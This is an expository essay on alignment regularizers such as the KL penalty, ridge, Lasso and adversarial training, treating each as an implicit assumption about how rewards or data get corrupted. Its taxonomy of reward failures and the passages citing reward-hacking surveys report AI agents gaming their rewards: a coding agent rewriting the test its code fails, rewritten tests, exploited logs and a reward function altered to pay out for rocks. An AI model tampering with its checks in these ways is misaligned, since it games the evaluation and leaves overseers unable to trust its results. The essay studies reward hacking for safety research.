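# What alignment regularizers assume about how rewards go wrong

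## What does it mean for a penalty to assume a threat?

A regularizer is a term that engineers add to a training objective to penalize properties they distrust, such as large weights or distance from a known starting point. Language models trained on human preferences need such a penalty because the training raises a score that only approximates what people want, and raising it too far does harm. Mathematicians have found that many regularizers lead to the same solution a designer would choose if they expected an adversary to corrupt the data, the inputs or the reward within fixed limits. Those limits amount to an assumption about what can go wrong, which we can compare with the failures that actually occur.

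*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, illustrates the assumption. The researchers collected 64,832 human judgments about which of two summaries was better. They used these to train a reward model, a network that takes in a post and a summary and returns a number. Then they used reinforcement learning to shift a language model toward summaries with high numbers. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate examples. But the reward model measured people's preferences imperfectly, and when the researchers optimized too hard against it, people liked the summaries less.

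To limit the damage, they penalized the model for drifting. They subtracted a coefficient times log(new probability / old probability) from each summary's score, where the old probability comes from the model before reward training. A summary that training has made ten times more likely loses 2.3 times the coefficient, and one whose probability has not changed loses nothing. The average of this log ratio over everything the new model writes is the KL divergence, and the amount subtracted is called the KL penalty.

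Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing distance from the original model. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps summaries from straying too far from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason assumes that the reward model's scores are reliable near such summaries and doubtful far from them. If the reward model fails in that way, the penalty is a sensible response. But the flaw could instead be that raters simply liked length too much. The trained models did write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%. A slightly longer summary differs little from what the original model would write, so the penalty would barely offset the undeserved reward.

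### Rewards, policies and worst cases

The language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible response a probability. A response's *true reward* is how well it gives the designers what they want, which nobody can compute. Training instead optimizes the *proxy reward*, the number the reward model gives the response. *Reward error* is the proxy minus the true reward, so it is positive when the proxy overrates a response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the same gap with the opposite sign. Positive errors are the dangerous ones, because a search for high scores finds overrated responses along with good ones. The *reference policy* is the model before reward training. "Penalty" is another word for regularizer, and λ is the penalty strength, the number that multiplies the penalty. Papers on language models mostly write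 it as β.

*Robust optimization* means choosing whatever does best in the worst case. The designer first writes down an *uncertainty set*, a collection of rewards any of which might be the true one, and then looks for the policy whose lowest average reward over that set is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r' \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r']$$

Here π is the policy, 𝓡 is the uncertainty set, r′ is one candidate reward from that set, and the last term is the average of r′ over the policy's responses. The word "adversary" refers to the minimum and doesn't imply that there is a real attacker.

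Suppose summary A scores 5, which could be too high by at most 1, and summary B scores 6, which could be too high by as much as 4. Plain maximization picks B. Robust optimization picks A, because A's worst case is 4 and B's is 2. An engineer who has never thought about worst cases, but finds B odd, might subtract a penalty of 4 from B's score and 1 from A's. This gives the same totals and the same choice. Whatever the engineer's motive, the penalty works as if B's score could be 4 too high. In this sense a penalty assumes a threat, and the uncertainty set behind it is its *implicit threat model*. If the engineer gives a third summary no penalty, the implicit threat model treats that summary's score as exact.

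Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, established the correspondence for a broad family of penalties on policies, the KL penalty among them. Write Ω(π) for the property under penalty and r for the proxy reward. For a single response their statement has the form

$$\max_{\pi}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\Omega(\pi)\big)\;=\;\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}_{\pi}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r']$$

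where the uncertainty set may depend on the policy. A guarantee comes with it. If the true reward lies anywhere in the set, the policy earns at least its penalized score, so that score is a floor. If the true reward lies outside the set, the guarantee lapses.

### Three questions for any regularizer

In a comment on Jeremy Gillen's forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that almost every non-degenerate regularization method is optimal for some robust optimization problem. So the fact that a penalty is optimal against some adversary is no reason to prefer it over another. Chan considered it more useful to ask which way of regularizing best captures "the robust optimization problems we want solved in practice".

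Gillen's post on soft optimization, which means deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring option, starts instead with the threat. Gillen assumes a measured bound on how badly a learned model of human values does on ordinary behaviour, then looks for the choice with the best worst case across every scoring of behaviour that fits the bound. The answer is often a quantilizer, a rule that picks at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the very best. The restraint therefore follows from an assumption about how reliable the proxy is. In training practice, people usually add the penalty first and then have to work out which assumption would justify it.

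We can make the threat a penalty assumes explicit by asking what the adversary may change, by how much, and where the uncertainty set allows no error.

The adversary may be able to alter the training data, the inputs or the reward, and protection against one does not automatically extend to the others. A classifier that withstands altered pixels may still have learned from raters who favor flattery. The threat also depends on how much error the adversary can introduce and how that error can be distributed. A limit of one point of error on every response differs from a limit of one point on average, because the average lets the adversary concentrate all the error in a single response.

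Designers seldom ask the third question, though it may matter most for alignment. Every uncertainty set allows for little or no proxy error in some places, and an optimizer can exploit a mistake there with almost no penalty. With the KL penalty, those places are the responses that the reference policy already gives most often.

### Five ways for a reward to fail

Answers to these questions need a yardstick. The table sorts reward failures into five kinds by the source of the error.

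| Kind of failure | What is wrong with the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random error, in either direction | A tired rater clicks on the wrong summary |
| Extrapolation error | The score is wrong on behaviour unlike the data behind it | Raters liked the longer of two short answers, so a ten-page answer scores higher still |
| Omission | Something that matters does not enter the score | A cleaning robot loses no points for breaking a vase |
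| Shared bias | Raters or checks err in the same direction on ordinary behaviour | Raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one |
| Tampering | The policy alters whatever produces the score | A coding agent rewrites the test that its code fails |

Much of the literature uses an older classification based on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

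Noise is the regressional variant: anyone who selects the highest scores selects luck along with quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the cost in a simple case. If true reward and noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected true reward of a response is its proxy reward times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

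If a score contains as much noise as signal, a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. A higher score still means a better response, so this kind of noise cannot make a model worse as training goes on. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used a large reward model as a stand-in for people, true reward rose and then fell. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimization moves the policy out of the region where the proxy and the goal were correlated.

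The extremal variant covers extrapolation error and, though it fits less well, omission. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) classify side effects such as the broken vase as extremal, arguing that the score stays constant along a dimension where the true reward varies. I would treat extrapolation error and omission separately because they need different fixes.

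Ratings of a few ten-page answers would correct a reward model that favors length, but more ratings wouldn't correct an omission if none of them depended on the vase. Omission is also still a problem in current systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a classic set of small safety puzzles into text and tests language models on them. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the task, the models scored high on the visible reward and poorly on the safety objective, and reinforcement learning widened the gap.

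Shared bias fits the Goodhart scheme badly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of a relationship between proxy and goal. A shared bias is already present in ordinary behaviour, and optimization turns a slight tendency into a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that did not, in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. These mentions became more common and spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. A goblin in a metaphor is ordinary English, so it would not have looked unfamiliar.

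Bias of this kind is also hard to detect or hedge against. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the proxy as a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and gives an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind recommends that models consider a range of possible rewards instead of settling on one, but concedes in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, that this does not help when the feedback is systematically biased. The experiments of Gao and colleagues could not have shown the problem, because their stand-in for people both supplied the labels and served as the ground truth.

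Tampering corresponds mainly to the causal variant. Krakovna and Kumar describe a game in which an agent should deliver diamonds but instead changes the reward function so that it rewards rocks. We can treat this as a positive reward error, but the error can be as large as the agent manages to make it, so any fixed limit on the adversary is hard to defend. The adversarial variant, where an agent with a different goal exploits the proxy, can involve any of the five failures. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists rewritten tests and exploited logs as typical of coding agents.

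A different classification, for rewards that designers write by hand, comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Their running example is a traffic controller that should keep commutes short and acceleration low:

- *Misweighting* gives the right considerations the wrong importance, for example by charging too little for acceleration. It resembles shared bias, with the designer in the place of the raters.
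- An *ontological* error measures the right idea by the wrong quantity, such as average speed in place of commute time. The two agree in normal traffic. They part when the controller stops a car from merging, so that the highway flows and the stopped car's passengers never arrive. In that case the failure is one of extrapolation.
- A *scope* error measures only part of the domain, such as highways but not side streets, which is a form of omission.

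The match is loose, because one of the ontological errors Pan and colleagues list, a score for pandemic policy that ignores political cost, is an omission. They tested nine flawed rewards on agents of increasing capability, and true reward fell in five cases. It fell in one of the four cases of misweighting and in four of the five cases of ontological or scope error. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but in this sample a wrong or incomplete measure lowered true reward more often than a wrong weight did.

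## When is shrinking a model's weights the same as guarding against bad data?

Researchers first worked out the link between penalties and adversaries for linear regression, more than twenty years before OpenAI's summarization project. In that setting, we can say exactly what an adversary may change, by how much, and where the uncertainty set allows no error.

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of measurements. Suppose we want to use two features of a summary to predict its rating: its length and the number of correct facts it contains. The data matrix X has one row per summary and one column per feature, y is the list of ratings, or targets, and w is the list of weights. The predictions are Xw, and the residuals y − Xw are their errors. The *norm* of a list of numbers, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Least squares, the standard method,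 picks the weights that minimize the norm of the residuals, ‖y − Xw‖.

Minimizing the squared residual norm alone can produce very large weights. Suppose longer summaries nearly always contain more facts, and length and number of facts are measured on the same scale. Weights of 103 and −96 then predict almost as well as 3 and 4, and which pair fits best depends on small random variations in the data. *Ridge regression* discourages the first pair by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared residual norm. The *Lasso* instead adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero, so the model ignores those features.

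The usual argument for such penalties doesn't assume an adversary. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents ridge as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Shrinking the weights makes them systematically off, but less dependent on the particular sample. To choose λ, the book describes cross-validation, which means fitting the model with different values of λ on part of the data and keeping the value that best predicts the rest.

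### From bad data to a penalty

In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) supposed that an engineer knows the matrix and the targets only to within some bound, and looked for the weights with the smallest worst-case residual norm. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) studied a similar problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*.

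In the simplest version the adversary may alter only the data matrix, replacing X with X + Δ. The budget limits the *Frobenius norm* of Δ, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, to at most λ. Then for any weights

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\lambda}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)w\| \;=\; \|y-Xw\|+\lambda\|w\|$$

The two sides are equal for every w, so the same w minimizes both. Choosing w against this adversary is therefore the same problem as penalizing the length of w.

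In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) prove a more general version in two steps, which apply directly to this case. We write z for the residuals y − Xw.

1. No permitted change can do more damage than the right-hand side. The new residuals are z − Δw, and by the triangle inequality their norm is at most ‖z‖ + ‖Δw‖. A matrix of Frobenius norm λ can turn w into a vector of length λ‖w‖ at most.
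2. One permitted change does exactly that much damage. Let the entry of Δ in row i and column j be −λ · (zᵢ/‖z‖) · (wⱼ/‖w‖). This matrix has Frobenius norm λ. It adds to the residuals a vector of length λ‖w‖ that points in the same direction as z, so the two lengths simply add up. (If the residuals are all zero, any other direction will do.)

Every row of the matrix in the second step is a multiple of w, so the matrix has rank one. The adversary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and it makes the largest changes to the examples the model already predicts worst.

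Suppose a model underestimates the ratings of four summaries by 1 each, so the residual norm is 2. Its weights are 3 and 4, so the weight vector has length 5, and the adversary's budget is 0.1. The adversary lowers the first feature by 0.03 and the second by 0.04 for every summary. Each prediction falls by 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25, so each residual grows to 1.25 and the norm becomes 2.5. This matches the formula, which gives 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5.

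### A separate budget for each feature gives the Lasso

The Frobenius budget lets the adversary move corruption from one feature to another. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave every column its own limit, which suits data whose features each come from a separate noisy process with errors of known size. If no column may shift by more than λ, the worst case is

$$\|y-Xw\|+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

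which contains the Lasso penalty. The proof barely changes. The adversary now shifts each column by its full allowance, in whichever direction makes the residuals longer, and column j contributes λ|wⱼ| to the damage.

With the same four summaries, the adversary can lower both features by 0.05 in every row, because a column of four 0.05 entries has length 0.1. Each prediction falls by 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.35, and the residual norm rises to 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7.

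This also explains why the Lasso drops features. A feature whose weight is currently zero is worth using only if it correlates with the residuals, and the adversary can shift the feature's column to cancel that correlation. If the shift fits within the column's budget, corruption could account for all of the feature's apparent usefulness, so the cautious choice is to leave its weight at zero. Xu and colleagues say that, essentially, a weight is nonzero if its feature stays relevant under every permitted disturbance.

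An adversary with a shared budget gains little by attacking a feature with a small weight. Adding a third weight of 0.1 to our pair raises the length only from 5 to about 5.001, but it raises the sum of absolute weights from 7 to 7.1. Ridge therefore keeps many small weights that the Lasso would remove.

A method that protects against one kind of disturbance can be fragile to another. Xu and colleagues also prove that a method that favors sparse solutions, those with many zero weights, cannot be stable. Stability here means that removing a single training example barely changes the fitted model's errors. The Lasso, for example, withstands small shifts in every feature column, but removing one training example can change which features it selects.

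### How much corruption does a given λ cover?

Textbook ridge squares both terms, and the worst-case formula squares neither. As the strength varies, the two versions trace out the same solutions, but they reach a given solution at different strengths. Write λ for the adversary's budget and λ_sq for the strength in textbook ridge. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the two agree when

$$\lambda_{\text{sq}}=\lambda\,\frac{\|y-Xw\|}{\|w\|}$$

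If (3, 4) were the best weights under a budget of 0.1, textbook ridge would give the same weights at a strength of 0.1 × 2/5 = 0.04. On another data set with the same best weights but residuals ten times as large, a strength of 0.04 would correspond to a budget of only 0.01. So we have to fit the model before we can convert a ridge strength into a budget. The Lasso needs a similar conversion, because its textbook form squares the residual norm but not the penalty.

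The squared version also has an exact interpretation of its own. *Robust approximation*, a section of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*, replaces the adversary with chance. If every entry of the data matrix contains an independent random error with mean zero and variance s², the average squared residual norm is

$$\|y-Xw\|^2+m\,s^2\,\|w\|^2$$

where m is the number of rows. This is textbook ridge with strength ms². In our example, 0.04 is the right strength against a hostile shift of total size 0.1. It is equally right against random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the eight entries, which would typically add up to a Frobenius norm of about 0.28. Random errors mostly cancel, so the same penalty covers more of them. Someone who sees only the penalty cannot tell which threat its user had in mind.

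More than one kind of adversary leads to the ridge penalty. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the penalty stays the same if the budget limits only the largest amount by which Δ can stretch any unit vector, instead of its Frobenius norm. The guarantee of ridge therefore covers more changes than the Frobenius derivation suggests. With 100 features and at least as many rows, it covers changes with ten times the Frobenius norm that the original budget allowed, as long as they spread evenly over all directions.

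El Ghaoui and Lebret saw a practical advantage in the worst-case reading because it gives a rigorous way to compute the penalty strength. An engineer who knows how accurate the instruments are can calculate λ before fitting the model. Cross-validation sets λ without that knowledge, and the result is a weaker basis for a claim about corruption because the held-out rows come from the same source as the rest. A fault that affects all the rows equally will not show up as prediction error.

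### Where the equivalence fails

If the adversary can move every entry of the matrix independently by up to 0.1, and the loss is still least squares, then with weights of 3 and 4 it can move each prediction by up to 0.7. When the model misses all four ratings by 1, the residual norm is 2, and the adversary can raise each residual to 1.7, for a norm of 3.4. When the model misses one rating by 2 and predicts the other three perfectly, the norm is again 2, but the adversary can only produce one residual of 2.7 and three of 0.7, for a norm of about 2.96. Adding a penalty on the weights gives the same total in both cases, because the weights and the original norm are the same, so it cannot match both worst-case norms.

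For this budget Bertsimas and Copenhaver can only bound the worst case. It lies between

$$\|y-Xw\|+\lambda\sum_j|w_j| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|y-Xw\|+\sqrt{m}\,\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

With 10,000 rows, the penalty in the upper bound is 100 times that in the lower one.

They also determine exactly when the equivalence holds for several families of budgets. The ℓp norm raises the absolute values of the entries to the power p, adds them and takes the pth root. Least squares uses p = 2. With p = 1 the norm is the sum of the absolute values, and with p = ∞ it is the largest of them. Suppose the loss is the ℓp norm of the residuals and the adversary's budget limits the ℓq norm of all the entries of Δ. A penalty on the weights then reproduces the worst case only if p = q, p = 1 or p = ∞. For least squares, the equivalence therefore holds only with the Frobenius budget, q = 2. If the budget instead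 limits each row of Δ separately, p must be 1 or ∞, which rules out least squares.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver add that where the equivalence fails, the robust and penalized problems may have no solution in common, whatever the penalty strength. The example in their appendix contains a slip, but a simpler example supports the point. Suppose a model with one weight predicts the targets 10, 10, 10 and 6 from a feature that always equals 1. Least squares sets the weight to the mean, 9, and any penalty on its size pulls it lower. If an adversary can change each feature value by up to 0.1, the best weight is about 9.23. This adversary adds the same amount to every absolute residual, so the three small misses count for more relative to the one large miss, and the best weight moves toward 10. Shrinking the weight in response to this threat would move it in the wrong direction.

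### Adversarial training of a linear model

Row-by-row budgets matter because machine learning mostly uses them. In *adversarial training*, a standard defense for neural networks, each training example gets its own worst-case shift before the model learns from it. Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, analyzed what this does to a linear model. If the adversary may shift each row by at most δ, the training objective becomes

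$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|z_i|+\delta\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

where n is the number of examples. The symbol ‖w‖₍*₎ stands for the length of w if δ limits the length of each row's shift, and for the sum of the absolute weights if δ limits each entry of the row. Multiplied out, the objective has three parts: the mean squared residual, δ² times ‖w‖₍*₎², and a cross term, 2δ‖w‖₍*₎ times the mean absolute residual. The first two would make an ordinary penalized regression. The cross term makes large weights more expensive when the model fits badly and cheaper when it fits well.

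The effect is most striking when there are more features than examples, so that many choices of weights fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every δ up to a threshold they compute from the data, adversarial training returns the *minimum-norm interpolator*, which has the smallest norm of all the weights that fit every target exactly. Ridge only approaches this solution as its penalty shrinks to zero.

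In the simplest case, there is one example with target 1 and a feature vector of length 1, so the model has a single weight a and predicts a. Adversarial training minimizes (|1 − a| + δ|a|)². The minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, when δ is below 1, and at a = 0 when δ is above 1, so the prediction jumps from 1 to 0 as δ passes 1. Ridge minimizes (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ), and this declines smoothly as λ grows. Ridge squares the error, so a small error adds very little to the loss and some shrinkage always lowers the total, whereas in adversarial training a small error adds to the loss in proportion to its size.

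With fewer features than examples, adversarial training can match ridge or the Lasso exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues show that this happens when no target is negative, every feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction overshoots its target. The mean absolute residual then equals the mean target, which doesn't depend on the weights. This turns the cross term into an ordinary penalty, so at some strength λ the solution is the same as ridge's if δ limits the length of each shift, or the Lasso's if δ limits each entry. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar relation holds approximately without the other conditions. On measurements from 442 diabetes patients, entry-limited adversarial training and the Lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights as their strengths varied.

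The cross term also has a practical benefit. In the error bounds Ribeiro and colleagues derive for entry-limited training, a suitable δ can be chosen without knowing how noisy the targets are, whereas a suitable Lasso penalty grows in proportion to the noise.

### The penalty takes its shape from the budget

Xu and colleagues prove a general rule for budgets that limit how far an adversary can shift the columns of the data. If the adversary shifts each column j by a length cⱼ, the largest possible increase in the residual norm is the sum of cⱼ|wⱼ|. The penalty is the largest such sum over all combinations of lengths the budget allows. The table applies this rule to weights (3, 4), a residual norm of 2 and a budget of 0.1.

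| What the adversary may do | Where the budget goes | Penalty on the weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole matrix by 0.1 in Frobenius norm | To columns in proportion to their weights | Length (ridge) | 2.5 |
| Shift each column by 0.1 | To every column in full | Sum of absolute values (Lasso) | 2.7 |
| Shift columns by lengths that add up to 0.1 | All to the column with the largest weight | Largest absolute value | 2.4 |

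Mathematicians call the norm in the penalty the *dual* of the norm in the budget. For any norm ‖·‖ the dual is

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le 1} v^\top w$$

where vᵀw is the sum of the products of matching entries. The dual of the dual is the original norm, so within this family of budgets we can also start from a penalty and recover the budget. The connection reaches beyond regression: *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, reports a similar result for support vector machines, a method of classification.

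Assuming the wrong shape for the data errors can make a fragile model look safe. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights of 0.01 each. Their length is 1, so a Frobenius budget of 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the worst case. Their absolute values add up to 100, so a budget of 0.1 for each column adds 10. The ridge penalty on this model is small, although small errors in all the features together could ruin its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same weakness in the interpolator with the smallest length. Their bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features when an adversary may shift every entry of a new input.

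All of these budgets cover errors in the features but not in the targets, which in our example are the human ratings. If the adversary may also shift the list of ratings by a vector of length up to η, the worst case rises by exactly η whatever the weights are, so the best weights don't change. El Ghaoui and Lebret's original problem covers errors in the feature matrix and the targets together. With a single joint budget, the targets act like one more column whose weight is fixed at −1, which in our example raises the worst case only from 2.5 to about 2.51.

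Bertsimas and Copenhaver suggest handling errors in the targets by changing the measure of error instead of the penalty. They note that minimizing the sum of absolute residuals generally handles such errors better than least squares, because a single extreme rating has less influence on the fit. This helps when a few ratings are far off, but not when every rater adds half a point for each extra sentence. Those ratings are consistent with one another, so a regression that includes length as a feature will learn the half point as if it were part of a summary's quality.

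## Does the equivalence survive in neural networks and under distribution shift?

In linear regression, a given shift in the features changes the prediction by the same amount for every example, which is why a worst case over the data can reduce to a simple penalty on the weights. A neural network may respond strongly to a shift around one input and hardly at all around another, so no single number computed from its weights measures the damage at every input. Linear classifiers already have part of this problem, because the usual loss hardly changes once a prediction is confidently right.

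### A penalty inside the loss

Suppose a linear classifier labels summaries as acceptable (y = 1) or unacceptable (y = −1) by the sign of wᵀx + b, where x lists a summary's features, w lists their weights, and b is a constant. Its *margin* on an example is y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the classifier labels the example correctly and grows with its confidence. Logistic regression picks the weights that minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)).

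Now let an adversary change each feature by up to ε, but not the label. The most damaging choice moves every feature by the full ε against the label. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, and the loss on the example becomes

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^\top x+b))\big)$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this objective, although the formula they printed has the right sign only for examples with y = 1. The penalty is the same sum that the Lasso uses, but here it sits inside the loss. With weights of 3 and 4 and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by 0.7 on every example, and the cost of that fall varies:

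| Example | Margin | Ordinary loss | Increase in the worst case | Lasso penalty at strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| Barely right | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Confidently wrong | −5 | 5.01 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Adversarial training barely penalizes large weights in a classifier that gets its examples right by a wide margin. The cross term that Ribeiro and colleagues found in adversarially trained regression works in a similar way. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the Lasso overestimates what such an adversary can do, and that the overestimate gets worse in networks with several layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they successfully trained a network against shifts of 0.25 per pixel. When they instead applied a Lasso penalty to the network's first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large,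 and training got stuck with more than 5% of the training examples wrong.

The adversary can still cause many errors where margins are small compared with the total size of the weights, which is common when there are many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When the adversary could change every pixel by 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

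### From weights to slopes

For a neural network, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for its loss, and S for the set of shifts the adversary may add to an input. If the worst-case loss is small, no permitted shift can cause the network to make a wrong prediction.

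To get a penalty out of this objective, we can pretend that the loss is a straight line near each input. The *input gradient*, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of the input increases. (Training itself uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the parameters.) A small shift δ then changes the loss by about δᵀ∇ₓL. If S contains all shifts of norm at most ε, the largest such change is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so the objective becomes approximately

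$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_*\big]$$

The duality from linear regression therefore still holds, with the slope of the loss replacing the weights. Limiting each entry of the shift again gives the sum of the absolute values of the slope's entries, and limiting the shift's overall length gives the slope's length. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives a range of training methods by varying the norm used to limit the shift.

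The approximation is good only for small shifts. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) showed that if the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, the penalized loss differs from the true worst case by at most a constant times ε². For the barely correct example in the table, the penalty is 0.23 and the true increase is 0.29. The penalty is too small here because the logistic loss curves upward, so the penalized loss doesn't give the guarantee that the exact worst case would.

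The gap can be much larger in a neural network. Suppose the loss has zero slope at a training example but rises around it as 50 times the squared distance. The gradient penalty there is zero, but a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. Training with the penalty could even produce a loss that is flat at the training examples and steep just beside them. Mądry and colleagues found that the most damaging shifts aligned less and less with the gradient as the permitted shift size grew, and some even pointed partly against it.

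Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst shift numerically during training, because computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks in general. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found very similar losses every time, which is good evidence that they weren't missing much, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs.

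Robustness also required considerably larger networks than ordinary accuracy did, because a network that must classify correctly throughout a region around each image needs a more complicated boundary between the classes. In linear regression, by contrast, preparing for the adversary meant shrinking the model's coefficients.

### Random noise instead of an adversary

Engineers had long used a gentler version of this training, in which they add random noise to the inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the penalty it implies. Tikhonov regularization is the general family to which ridge belongs. If each input entry receives independent noise with mean zero and a small variance s², and the loss is squared error, training with noise is approximately the same as minimizing

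$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]+s^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\big]$$

where f(x) is the network's output. A direct expansion also produces a term with second derivatives, multiplied by the prediction error. Bishop showed that this term can be dropped for the purposes of training. For a good fit the errors average out to zero around each input, and the term with them. In a linear model the gradient of f is simply w, so the penalty reduces to textbook ridge, as it did when Boyd and Vandenberghe added random errors to the data matrix.

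As in ridge regression, random shifts do much less damage than adversarial ones. If all 784 pixels in an MNIST image have equal weight, an adversary's shifts add up to 784 times the effect of shifting one pixel, while random shifts of the same size typically add up to only 28 times, the square root of 784. The difference showed up in experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, where an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random shifts of the full permitted size on every pixel reduced this only to 86.2%, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

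Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) connected the two cases in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*. Their adversary picks a distribution of shifts within a fixed radius of each input, and a weighted term in its objective discourages departures from uniformly random noise. They studied the limit as both the radius and this weight become small. If the weight falls much faster than the radius, the adversary is almost unrestricted within the radius, and the resulting penalty is the dual norm of the gradient. If the radius falls much faster, the adversary stays close to noise, and the penalty grows with the square of the gradient's size. When both fall at the same rate, the penalty lies between these extremes. The derivation needs a smooth loss and holds only in the limit, but the training method itself doesn't rely on the straight-line approximation. In the paper's experiments, it did better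 than methods that rely on that approximation when the shifts were moderately large.

### One budget for the whole data set

Adversarial training limits how much the adversary can change each example. New users or topics change the data as a whole, which researchers call *distribution shift*. To prepare a model for this, the designer can instead limit the total change across all examples and let the adversary choose which ones to alter.

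The *Wasserstein distance* measures such a change by how far the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Its order, p, determines how the individual distances are combined. With p = 1 the distance is the average move, with p = 2 the root mean square, and with p = ∞ the largest single move. Bounding the p = ∞ distance puts the same limit on how far each example can move, which is adversarial training again.

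Gao, Chen and Kleywegt proved that for a small budget ε the worst average loss is approximately the ordinary average plus ε times a summary of the slopes. Suppose half the examples have an input gradient of norm 1 and the other half of norm 7, and ε is 0.1:

| What the budget limits | Penalty | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The largest move (p = ∞) | ε times the mean slope | 0.4 |
| The root mean square move (p = 2) | ε times the root mean square slope | 0.5 |
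| The average move (p = 1) | ε times the largest slope | 0.7 |

The steepest examples matter more when the adversary can concentrate its budget more freely. For p = 2 and p = ∞, the result requires a gradient that doesn't change too abruptly, and the error vanishes faster than ε. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the p = 2 version for language models.

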